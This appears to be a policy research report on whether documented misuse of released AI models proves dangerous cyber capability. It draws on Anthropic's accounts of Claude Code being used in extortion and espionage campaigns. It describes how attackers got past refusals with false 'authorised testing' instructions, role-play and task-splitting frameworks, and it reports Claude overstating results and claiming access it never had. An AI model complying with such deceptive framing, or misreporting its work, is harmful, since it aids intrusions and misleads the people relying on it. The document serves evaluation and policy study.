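# Observed malicious use as the first conclusive evidence of dangerous AI capability

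## Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Developers of the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, but the results are often inconclusive. Meanwhile, attackers have used released models in real crimes. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that criminals and a state-sponsored group had used Claude to do much of the work in extortion and espionage campaigns. This report calls such cases *observed misuse*, meaning malicious use of a released model that someone has detected and documented. They are evidence about what a model can do. Anyone who must decide when a model needs more protection, or when development should stop, needs to know how strong that evidence is and whether developers can get equally strong evidence earlier.

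### Abilities, tests, thresholds and safeguards

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI model that could let someone, or the model itself, cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for such abilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One dangerous capability is finding unknown flaws in well-defended software and turning them into working attacks without human guidance.

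Many impressive skills are not dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), Carter Musheno counts a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. The constraint depends on the actor. A state intelligence service already employs people who write attack code, so a model that writes it too may only save time. A small criminal gang may become able to mount an attack that was previously beyond it. *Uplift* is what an actor achieves with a model beyond what the same actor would achieve without it.

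In a *pre-deployment evaluation*, the developer or an outside tester tests a model's abilities before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a programming model, describes three cyber tests. In the first, the model worked on professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a prepared program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the second, CVE-Bench, it had to find and exploit real flaws in web applications from the outside, without a description of the flaw or access to the source code. In the third, Cyber Range, it had to carry out a multi-step operation across a simulated computer network.

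*Frontier Capability Assessments*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common ways to interpret scores like these. The quickest is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. Developers can also look for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think an attacker must have and usually lacks. The most demanding way is to simulate a large part of the attack, with some participants using the model and others working without it, which measures uplift directly.

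A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection or a halt. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep cyber operations from scaling, for instance by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires protections against misuse before it releases the model. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's 2025 rule for Critical models was to halt development until it had specified adequate protections. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was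 revising the framework, but OpenAI still applied this definition of Critical in September.

*Safeguards* are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to prevent misuse of a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned a *restricted release* of Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, meaning that only selected users would get access, before or instead of a general release. A developer has far less control over an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

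Safeguards change what users can get out of a model but leave its underlying ability in place, so testers have to distinguish between the two. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals in its biology tests as successes to avoid mistaking a refusal for inability.

### Two kinds of evidence

Doctors distinguish between tests that can rule out a disease and tests that can confirm it. Suppose a blood marker rises in nearly every patient with a certain disease, but also in many patients with something milder. A normal reading makes the disease very unlikely, while a raised reading is only a reason to order further tests. Medical students learn two mnemonics for this. A negative result on a highly sensitive test, which detects almost every real case, rules the disease out (SNOUT). A positive result on a highly specific test, which seldom reacts in people without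 the disease, rules it in (SPIN).

The same distinction applies to AI models. *Rule-out evidence* is strong enough to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and *rule-in evidence* is strong enough to conclude that it has one. OpenAI's cyber tests show that a developer can lose rule-out evidence without gaining rule-in evidence.

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale the damage or avoid detection. If severe harm requires all three, a poor result on any one is enough to place a model below the threshold and rule the danger out. The preceding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer use this argument to show that the model was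 safe.

Passing these tests does not show that a model is dangerous, because they are easier than real attacks. The puzzles follow scripted paths. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws matter less in practice than those deep inside an operating system. The imitation network had no defenders to notice an intruder and less clutter than a real network. OpenAI therefore described success on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. The two models also had similar scores on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, with 87% for the older one and 90% for the newer one.

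Righetti (2024) argues in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that a model that fails a dangerous capability test is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's procedure accounts for this asymmetry. When a model is found to remove a bottleneck, the developer next adds precautionary safeguards or runs a harder assessment.

A tester also needs many failed trials before concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a statistical test of whether the model's true success rate is below some safe limit, given the number of independent trials and the number of successes. If a model fails all of 20 trials, its true success rate could still be almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate an attacker who makes 20 independent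 attempts will very probably succeed at least once. To conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 failures in a row. They found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities rested on too few trials to support the policy claims made from them.

They also observe that positive evidence is easy to produce. This is consistent with Righetti's point, because one success proves that a model can do the task in the test, but more trials of the same task do not show whether that task is close enough to real harm.

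A danger that can be neither ruled out nor convincingly shown is in what *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) calls the *grey zone*, between a good case that risk is low and a compelling case that it is high. Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy of the same name, described a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that risk is low, but the results don't prove that risk is high. The same problem arises with automated AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for this ability, but added that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence.

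Both companies have handled the grey zone with a *precautionary trigger*, a rule that applies protections once a danger can no longer be ruled out, even if it is unproven. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on this basis, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category.

A model can also leave the grey zone, as OpenAI's Astra did. On August 7, 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. By September 1, experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and build working attacks from them, and OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. The general release followed two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

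### How strong a piece of evidence is

The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on the difference between a suggestive result and a decisive one. For an AI model, it is the probability of an observation if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same observation if it is not. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the model is dangerous, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Medicine uses the ratio in the same way. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes how to start with the probability of disease before a test and apply the ratio to get the probability after it.

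The calculation runs on odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

For example, suppose experts put the probability that a new model is dangerous at 20%, which gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The model then gets a high benchmark score, which is twice as likely if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. The odds double to 0.5, a probability of 33%. Now suppose the first news is instead a confirmed attack, which is 50 times as likely if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. The odds rise from 0.25 to 12.5, a probability of 93%.

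The table fills in figures, also invented, that would produce these ratios, and adds what follows when the observation fails to appear.

| Observation | Probability if dangerous | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 95% | 47.5% | 2 | 33% |
| Low benchmark score | 5% | 52.5% | about 0.1 | 2% |
| Confirmed attack | 50% | 1% | 50 | 93% |
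| No confirmed attack | 50% | 99% | about 0.5 | 11% |

The benchmark in this example is good for ruling danger out but poor for ruling it in. Almost every dangerous model would score high, so a low score is strong evidence against danger, but nearly half of the harmless models would score high too. A confirmed attack greatly raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous, while the absence of one only lowers it from 20% to 11%, because half of the dangerous models would produce no confirmed attack in the period. Someone who waits for misuse as proof of danger therefore has little reason to be reassured when none has been seen.

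The ratio needed to count as conclusive is partly a matter of convention. The guidelines in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* say that a ratio above 10 produces a large and often conclusive change, and one between 2 and 5 a small change. *Clinical classification in low back pain* accepts any ratio above 2 as useful for ruling a disorder in. The starting probability also matters. The main criticism in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* is that the two mnemonics mislead when a doctor ignores how common the disease is. If the experts in the example had started at 1% instead of 20%, the same confirmed attack would have raised their estimate only to 34%.

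The ratios are also harder to estimate for AI than for medicine. Medical researchers can estimate a ratio from many patients whose true condition they know. Nobody has a comparable collection of AI models known to be dangerous or harmless, so any ratio for a benchmark or an attack is a judgment. The ratio of 50 in the example depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance that investigators would confirm such an attack even if the model had added little to it.

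### The thesis in three claims

The thesis under examination is that attacks like those of 2025 are the first proof that a model is dangerous, and that proof will usually arrive this way. It combines three claims:

1. Observed misuse is conclusive. A documented attack is strong enough, as rule-in evidence, to settle that the model has a dangerous capability.
2. It comes first. Attackers supplied such proof before any test did.
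3. It will typically come first. For most future models and most kinds of danger, decisive proof will again appear only after release.

The first claim is about the strength of evidence and could be true even if the other two are false. The second is historical, so the dates of tests, releases and attacks are direct evidence for or against it. The third is a forecast about frequency, so a single exception such as Astra does not refute it. A single confirming case also does little to establish it, because the frequency may differ between cyberattacks and biology and may change as testing improves.

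## The extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025

The claim that attackers supplied the first proof of dangerous AI capability starts from two cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, an extortion campaign in August and an espionage campaign in November. Almost everything the public knows about either case comes from Anthropic, which had records of what Claude did but also an interest in how the cases were perceived. Their value as evidence therefore depends partly on how credible Anthropic's account is.

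Both attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude made for programmers. It works as an *agent*, meaning it can run commands on a computer, read the results and choose the next step, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions.

### The extortion case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) labels the extortionist GTG-2002. This single operator may have hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker copied sensitive data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting files and selling back the key as ransomware gangs usually do. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

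The operator began by writing a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, with preferred methods, target priorities and a false statement that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic divides what followed into five phases. In the first, Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. The choice of victims depended largely on what these scans found. In the second, Claude helped during live break-ins by identifying the most important machines on each network and collecting login details. In the third, it wrote malware and rewrote it when the first versions failed.

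In the fourth phase, Claude extracted and sorted social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by American arms-export rules. Finally, it used the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's own figures and set deadlines of two or three days. It also drew up "profit plans", which set out the options of extorting the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, or blackmailing individuals named in the data.

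Anthropic's two accounts of who was in charge do not quite match. In August it wrote that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into a network and which data to take. In November, to show how much further the second attacker had gone, it wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the first case and had directed the operations. Both accounts could be true if the operator steered each session and left the details to Claude. But Anthropic published no estimate of how the work was divided, and the instruction file and ransom note it published are simulated. The case is better evidence that Claude did hands-on work at every stage than that it could have run the campaign with little supervision.

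### The espionage case

The second case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that as many as four succeeded, which would be a success rate of about 13%.

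The attackers first built what Anthropic calls a framework, a program that split an intrusion into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude, tracked progress and collected the results. Claude operated ordinary security-testing software, most of it freely available. The table follows Anthropic's six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work |
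| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once and listed possible weak points | Gave the instruction to start and reviewed the findings |
| 3. Finding and testing flaws | Identified flaws, wrote attack code, tested it and reported the results | Approved the move to a live break-in |
| 4. Moving deeper | Collected login details and worked out which systems they opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
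| 5. Taking data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved what to take out |
| 6. Documentation | Kept a running record of the whole attack | Used the record to resume work and, it appears, passed access on to other teams |

People therefore still made the main decisions: whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins, and what to take. Anthropic's shorter post gives the number of such decisions as perhaps four to six per campaign. The work could not continue without human approval at these points. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that after reconnaissance Claude sent back a list of what it had found and waited for a person to review it before continuing.

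Claude's output was unreliable. It frequently overstated results and occasionally included invented ones. Some of the logins it reported did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would sometimes report access to an internal system it had not entered. The operators therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic describes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

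### The "80 to 90 percent" figure

Most coverage of the espionage case repeated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, but Anthropic has defined that figure in different ways. In the full report, it is the share of "tactical" work that Claude did independently, with people contributing 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". In the Anthropic post, it is a share of the whole campaign, which includes choosing targets and setting strategy as well as tactical work. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, described it as a share of the campaign's tasks in sworn testimony to Congress in December 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). A count of tasks gives a five-minute job the same weight as one that takes a day.

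Anthropic could see what Claude did but not what the operators did elsewhere, so it inferred how the work was divided from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its post and corrected this the next day.) Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material and not composing explanations for a human reader.

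The rate of several requests a second is good evidence that software was operating Claude, since nobody can type that fast. It is much weaker evidence that Claude did any particular percentage of the work, because an ordinary automated scan also produces requests at that speed, and a request that tries one password counts as much as one that produces working attack code.

The full report contains two worked examples that give times for both sides. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the two did not work at the same moment, the human share of the time is

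human minutes / (human minutes + model minutes)

In the first example, people's share of the time is lowest if the shortest review went with the longest run, which gives 2 / (2 + 240), or 0.8%. It is highest if the longest review went with the shortest run, which gives 10 / (10 + 60), or 14%. The same calculations for the second example give 1.4% and 14%, so people accounted for about 1 to 14% of the time across both. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long runs, the share was 3 to 5%.

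That is mostly below Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20 percent for human effort, but the two don't conflict, because one measures time and the other effort. A manager who spends ten minutes deciding whether to approve a team's week of work has contributed little of the time but possibly much of the judgment. Hours are also an odd unit for a model's work, since a model may do in one hour what would take a person several days, or spend that hour repeatedly trying something that won't work.

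Counting steps gives a third answer. The first example lists 14 actions for Claude and two for the operator, so Claude's share is 88%. The second lists nine and two, or 82%. Both fall inside Anthropic's range, although the company does not present them as the basis for it. But the share depends on how finely one divides the work. The report groups Claude's 14 actions in the first example under five headings, and if each heading counts as one task, Claude's share drops to about 70%.

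All of these calculations leave out the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. He also told The Wall Street Journal that the attacks were launched "literally with the click of a button". The two statements are compatible, because people had to build the framework before they could launch attacks that way. The examples also show sequences that worked, so they leave out the time the operators spent on invented logins and other dead ends.

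Graham also gave Congress what he called a preliminary estimate that one operator using Claude had managed the work of a ten-person team. One manager and ten workers would put the human share at about 9 percent, close to the low end of Anthropic's range of 10 to 20 percent. This match adds little support for Anthropic's range, however, because Graham cited its figure of 80 to 90 percent for the AI's share to illustrate his team estimate.

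Outside academics quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about the number. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found 90% hard to accept because Claude's errors needed manual correction, and thought existing scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details were plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial and thought the novelty was that the AI largely ran the sequence of steps. Klein conceded that the operation was not "fully automatic or fully agentic", and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "partially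 autonomous", which seems fair. The figure is best read as Anthropic's judgment that Claude carried out most of the hands-on steps once the framework was running.

### Doubts about the espionage report

Security specialists began to criticise the November report within days. Some of their objections concern whether anyone can check the account, some whether the attack was impressive, and others whether Anthropic had reason to exaggerate.

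Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the computers it came from or the fingerprints of the files it left behind. Investigators normally publish these so that other organisations can search their own systems. Toby Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without them, defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims. Jeremy Kirk, an analyst at the threat intelligence company Intel 471, called the report "odd" in Information Age's *World’s first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI*, because its 13 pages had none of the usual components of such a document. Fuller disclosure was possible. As the technology news site The Stack noted, the security firm Volexity had published indicators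 a month earlier with its own report on a China-linked group that used language models.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham repeated this under oath and added that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Anthropic had also given partners indicators from the extortion case. Some outsiders, though not the public, could therefore check part of the story.

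Published indicators could have shown that an intrusion had happened and that the same attacker had been active elsewhere, but not how much of the work Claude had done, so they would have settled less than the critics implied. Measuring Claude's share would require the kind of detail that Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for in CyberScoop: samples of the prompts and code, the points where the model failed, and how often people had to step in. Only Anthropic and the attackers could supply that detail, and Anthropic released little of it.

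Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Jonathan Allon, a Palo Alto Networks executive, called it a "bog standard attack" of a kind he saw every day. Daniel Card, another security professional, said attackers still break into most organisations with simple scripts because the victims neglect passwords and updates. Anthropic does not dispute any of this. Its report describes the tools as standard, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The objection therefore makes the attack less alarming but gives no reason to doubt Anthropic's account. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, said the change was that an AI agent took the place of the person who would normally operate the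 tools, which leaves defenders less time to notice and respond.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the account itself. He told the news site Ars Technica, in remarks that TechRadar reprinted, that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. He asked why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to deal with flattery, stonewalling and hallucination. Murray similarly worried that the attackers appeared to have got more reliable work out of Claude Code than users usually get.

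Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of the work the model did, not a success rate, as Tentler's question assumes. A model can carry out nine-tenths of the steps in an operation and do many of them badly. That seems to have happened here, since the attacks on most targets failed and the operators had to filter out false findings. Murray himself suggested that hallucination might explain the low success rate.

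The attackers got round the refusals by passing the work off as legitimate security testing. When Murray openly asked Claude Code for a hacking program, it bluntly refused, but he noted that people have used role-play to get past such safeguards since the first days of ChatGPT. The obedience that Tentler found incredible may have been unusual, but it was not unique to these attackers. Researchers at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a publicly available version of ChatGPT. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, told the House hearing about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network.

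The bluntest critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that Anthropic was frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He told a US senator who had taken up the report that the senator was being manipulated by people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour companies already in the market. Card called the affair a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack cited a 2024 case in which Anthropic's security chief had to back away from a claim about an earlier model's skill at finding software flaws, after a researcher pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

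Anthropic did stand to gain, because the report advertised how much work its product could do and the company used the case to argue for its policies. Graham cited it to Congress in support of government testing of models and limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic used it in the post to defend the continued release of capable models. But Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards had failed and that its model had given the attackers false results, and a company interested only in advertising could have left out the false results. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta released open-weight models of its own. He identified no error in the report, but his charge is a reason to give less weight to the parts where Anthropic had the most room for interpretation, above all the autonomy figure.

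Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American service when they could use private models, and wondered whether they had wanted to be seen. Graham said they chose it because the American models were better. He based the attribution to China on the attackers' concealed network, their choice of targets and their working habits, which followed Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China. A wrong attribution would somewhat damage Anthropic's credibility, but it would not change what Claude did.

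### Outside confirmation

Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but it did not name the targets. It told The Wall Street Journal that the US government was not among those breached, but would not say whether any part of the government had been a target.

Much of the apparent confirmation repeats Anthropic's account. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that many security teams consult, has an entry on the campaign that lists more than 20 techniques. Nearly all of them cite the same source, and the details match Anthropic's report. The House hearing added sworn testimony from Graham, which makes lying riskier. But none of the four witnesses worked for a victim or for an agency that had investigated the attack. Besides Graham, they came from Google, a quantum-security company and a venture capital firm.

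Later accounts also introduced mistakes. Coates's written testimony referred to targets "across the United States", and one congressman spoke of an attack on American organisations, whereas Graham had described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. CyberScoop opened its article by saying that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, but 30 was the approximate number of targets.

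Independent evidence supports the wider trend. In the summer of 2025 Volexity found China-backed hackers using language models to choose targets, write deceptive emails and produce malware. It inferred this partly from the campaign's speed and from nonsensical decisions that a human would have been unlikely to make. Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google, testified that his company had found malware in active use that used AI models to write new code as it ran. Both findings make Anthropic's account less surprising, as do the AI-assisted attacks reported in 2026, but neither confirms the attack on the 30 organisations or Claude's share of the work.

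The extortion case has received less scrutiny but has much the same limits. Anthropic did not name those victims either, and it shared the technical indicators only with its partners.

### Updating on an unreliable reporter

The likelihood ratio can account for a source that may exaggerate. The earlier example concerned a confirmed attack, but here we know only that a company has published a report of one. A company could also publish such a report when the model lacks the capability described, because the company had misread its records, counted generously or wanted attention.

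Suppose, with invented numbers, that the report would appear 50% of the time if the capability is real and 5% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.05, or 10. Someone who gave the capability a 20% chance of being real before seeing the report had odds of 0.25. The report raises those odds to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%.

The confirmed attack in the earlier example raised the same person's estimate to 93%. The only difference is the chance of a false alarm, which was 1% there and is 5% here. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's report can be restated as a disagreement about this chance. A reader who thinks the company would publish such a report 25% of the time if the AI lacked the capability gets a ratio of 2 and ends at 33%. A reader who thinks Anthropic was equally likely to publish it whether or not the AI had the capability should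 stay at 20%.

By the same calculation, repeating Anthropic's report should not count as confirming it. Once the report is public, a catalogue entry based on it is about equally likely whether the report is right or wrong, so the entry's ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays at about 71%. A victim's account of the break-in, drawn from its own records, would add new evidence. If that account also had a ratio of 10, and its errors were independent of Anthropic's, the odds would rise from 2.5 to 25 and the probability to 96%.

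However, the report's claims need separate false-alarm rates. Anthropic could be wrong that Claude did hands-on work in real intrusions only if it had invented or badly misread a large body of its own records, and then defended the result under oath. The 80 to 90 percent figure could be wrong just because Anthropic divided the tasks in a flattering way. A rate of 5% or lower seems reasonable for the first claim but would be much too low for the second.

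## What an observed attack proves about a model

Anthropic's records make it likely that Claude did hands-on work in the intrusions of 2025. Whether that makes Claude a dangerous model is a further question. Getting from "this attack happened" to "this model has a dangerous capability" takes four premises:

1. The model did the work.
2. The actor could not have done as much without the model.
3. The harm reaches a level that matters.
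4. The result reflects the model's ability, not the actor's software or skill.

Doubts about the premises compound. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the model did the work, and 70% sure of each of the three later premises given the ones before it. The probability that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 33%. If any premise is false, the model may still be dangerous, but the attack does not prove it.

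### Four cases from 2026

The two campaigns of 2025 offer little variety for testing the premises. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including four by very different attackers.

GTG-20006 is a Russian-speaking espionage operation. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole designs from makers of military drones.

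GTG-10007 is a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha. Two of its operators were undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organisations and ran an ongoing programme to find unknown flaws in security products.

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking, politically motivated hacker who targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. This person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

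Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable it had found. They show what attackers can do with Claude, but not how attackers usually use it.

### Did the model do the work?

This premise has the best evidence of the four. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all of this.

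In GTG-10007's flaw-finding programme, Claude loaded the internal software of network devices into a decompiler, a tool that turns finished programs back into something like readable code. Over thousands of calls to the decompiler, Claude identified possible flaws, wrote code to attack them, and tested that code on laboratory copies until it worked. GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products had detected its malware. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

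All this evidence comes from the same source as in 2025, which has a stake in what it reports, but one case has some outside support. GTG-20006 compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to servers that delivered malware. Microsoft had published its own report on this method in July 2026, which makes it harder to doubt that the attacks happened but does not show that Claude carried them out.

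People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. How much else they did is sometimes unclear. Anthropic writes that GTG-10007 limited its hands-on intrusions to victims in China, but also that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The two statements are consistent if an automated workflow took the foreign records. That would be good evidence of autonomy, but Anthropic does not say that this happened.

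It can also be hard to tell which model an attack relied on. The hacktivist's system compared findings from several AI models, and Anthropic's records would cover only Claude. Another group, GTG-50021, sold cheap "Claude access" that secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, so an attacker who bought it could sincerely but wrongly report using Claude.

### Did the actor need the model?

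In its threat report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Judging by the cases, depth covers both how far an attacker gets into a victim's systems and how specialised the work is. The table sorts some of the reported facts by speed, scale and depth.

| Actor | Speed | Scale | Depth |
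|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Agents rebuilt malware as soon as they saw that a security product had detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted, mail records taken from at least 8 | Several days of reverse-engineering recovered the design of a drone's vision system |
| GTG-10007, group with two undergraduates | More than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month | About 50 organisations targeted | Unknown flaws in a major security product, and working attack code for several families of network devices |
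| GTG-50014, ShinyHunters affiliates | From one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | Data of about 200 companies taken through one provider | Moved from a supplier's systems into its customers' accounts |
| GTG-50029, lone hacktivist | Wrote and debugged a new exploit in a single session | 42 targets, at least 14 entered | A previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, used on at least four sites, and tampered backups that would reinfect a victim |

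Every entry describes what people did with AI. Measuring uplift also requires estimating what the same people would have achieved without it, and Anthropic relies on judgment for that estimate. It writes that such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier, but it does not compare the campaigns with the same actors' earlier work.

The hacktivist broke into 14 of 42 targets with AI, but the model's contribution depends on how many they would have broken into without it, which is unknown. If they would have managed 2, the model accounts for 12 of the 14 break-ins, or 86%. If they were already a good hacker and would have managed 10, the model accounts for 4, or 29%. Anthropic's records of the campaign would look much the same in both cases.

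We know little about how skilled these people were to begin with. Anthropic presents the hacktivist as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into serious threats, but its main evidence is that one person did so much. Anthropic also argues that we can no longer tell who is behind an operation from its sophistication. If so, we can't tell from this one whether the hacktivist started as a beginner or an expert. The undergraduates were hardly novices. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

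Some of the measurements are still better evidence of uplift than others, and volume is probably among the weakest. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys. But the search ran on TruffleHog, an existing scanner that needs no AI model, and a competent programmer could have built a similar pipeline. Claude may have saved the affiliate a lot of work without making anything newly possible.

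The specialised work is stronger evidence of capability. Few people can find an unknown flaw in a security product and turn it into a working attack, and running more scans does not replace that expertise. If two students really could not do this before, Claude gave them an ability that used to be scarce. Some caution is still needed, because the dozen or more findings on network devices were only possible flaws, and the group had confirmed several flaws in the security product only in its own laboratory.

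In its guidance, the Frontier Model Forum asks companies to identify the stages of an attack at which AI help would be "necessary or significantly advantageous". The 2026 cases provide plenty of evidence that Claude was advantageous, but much less that it was necessary.

### Without which model?

"Without the model" can also mean different things. The misuse thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) compare a model with a world that has no generative AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline for judging whether a danger is new. Automated break-ins of this kind look like substantial uplift against either baseline.

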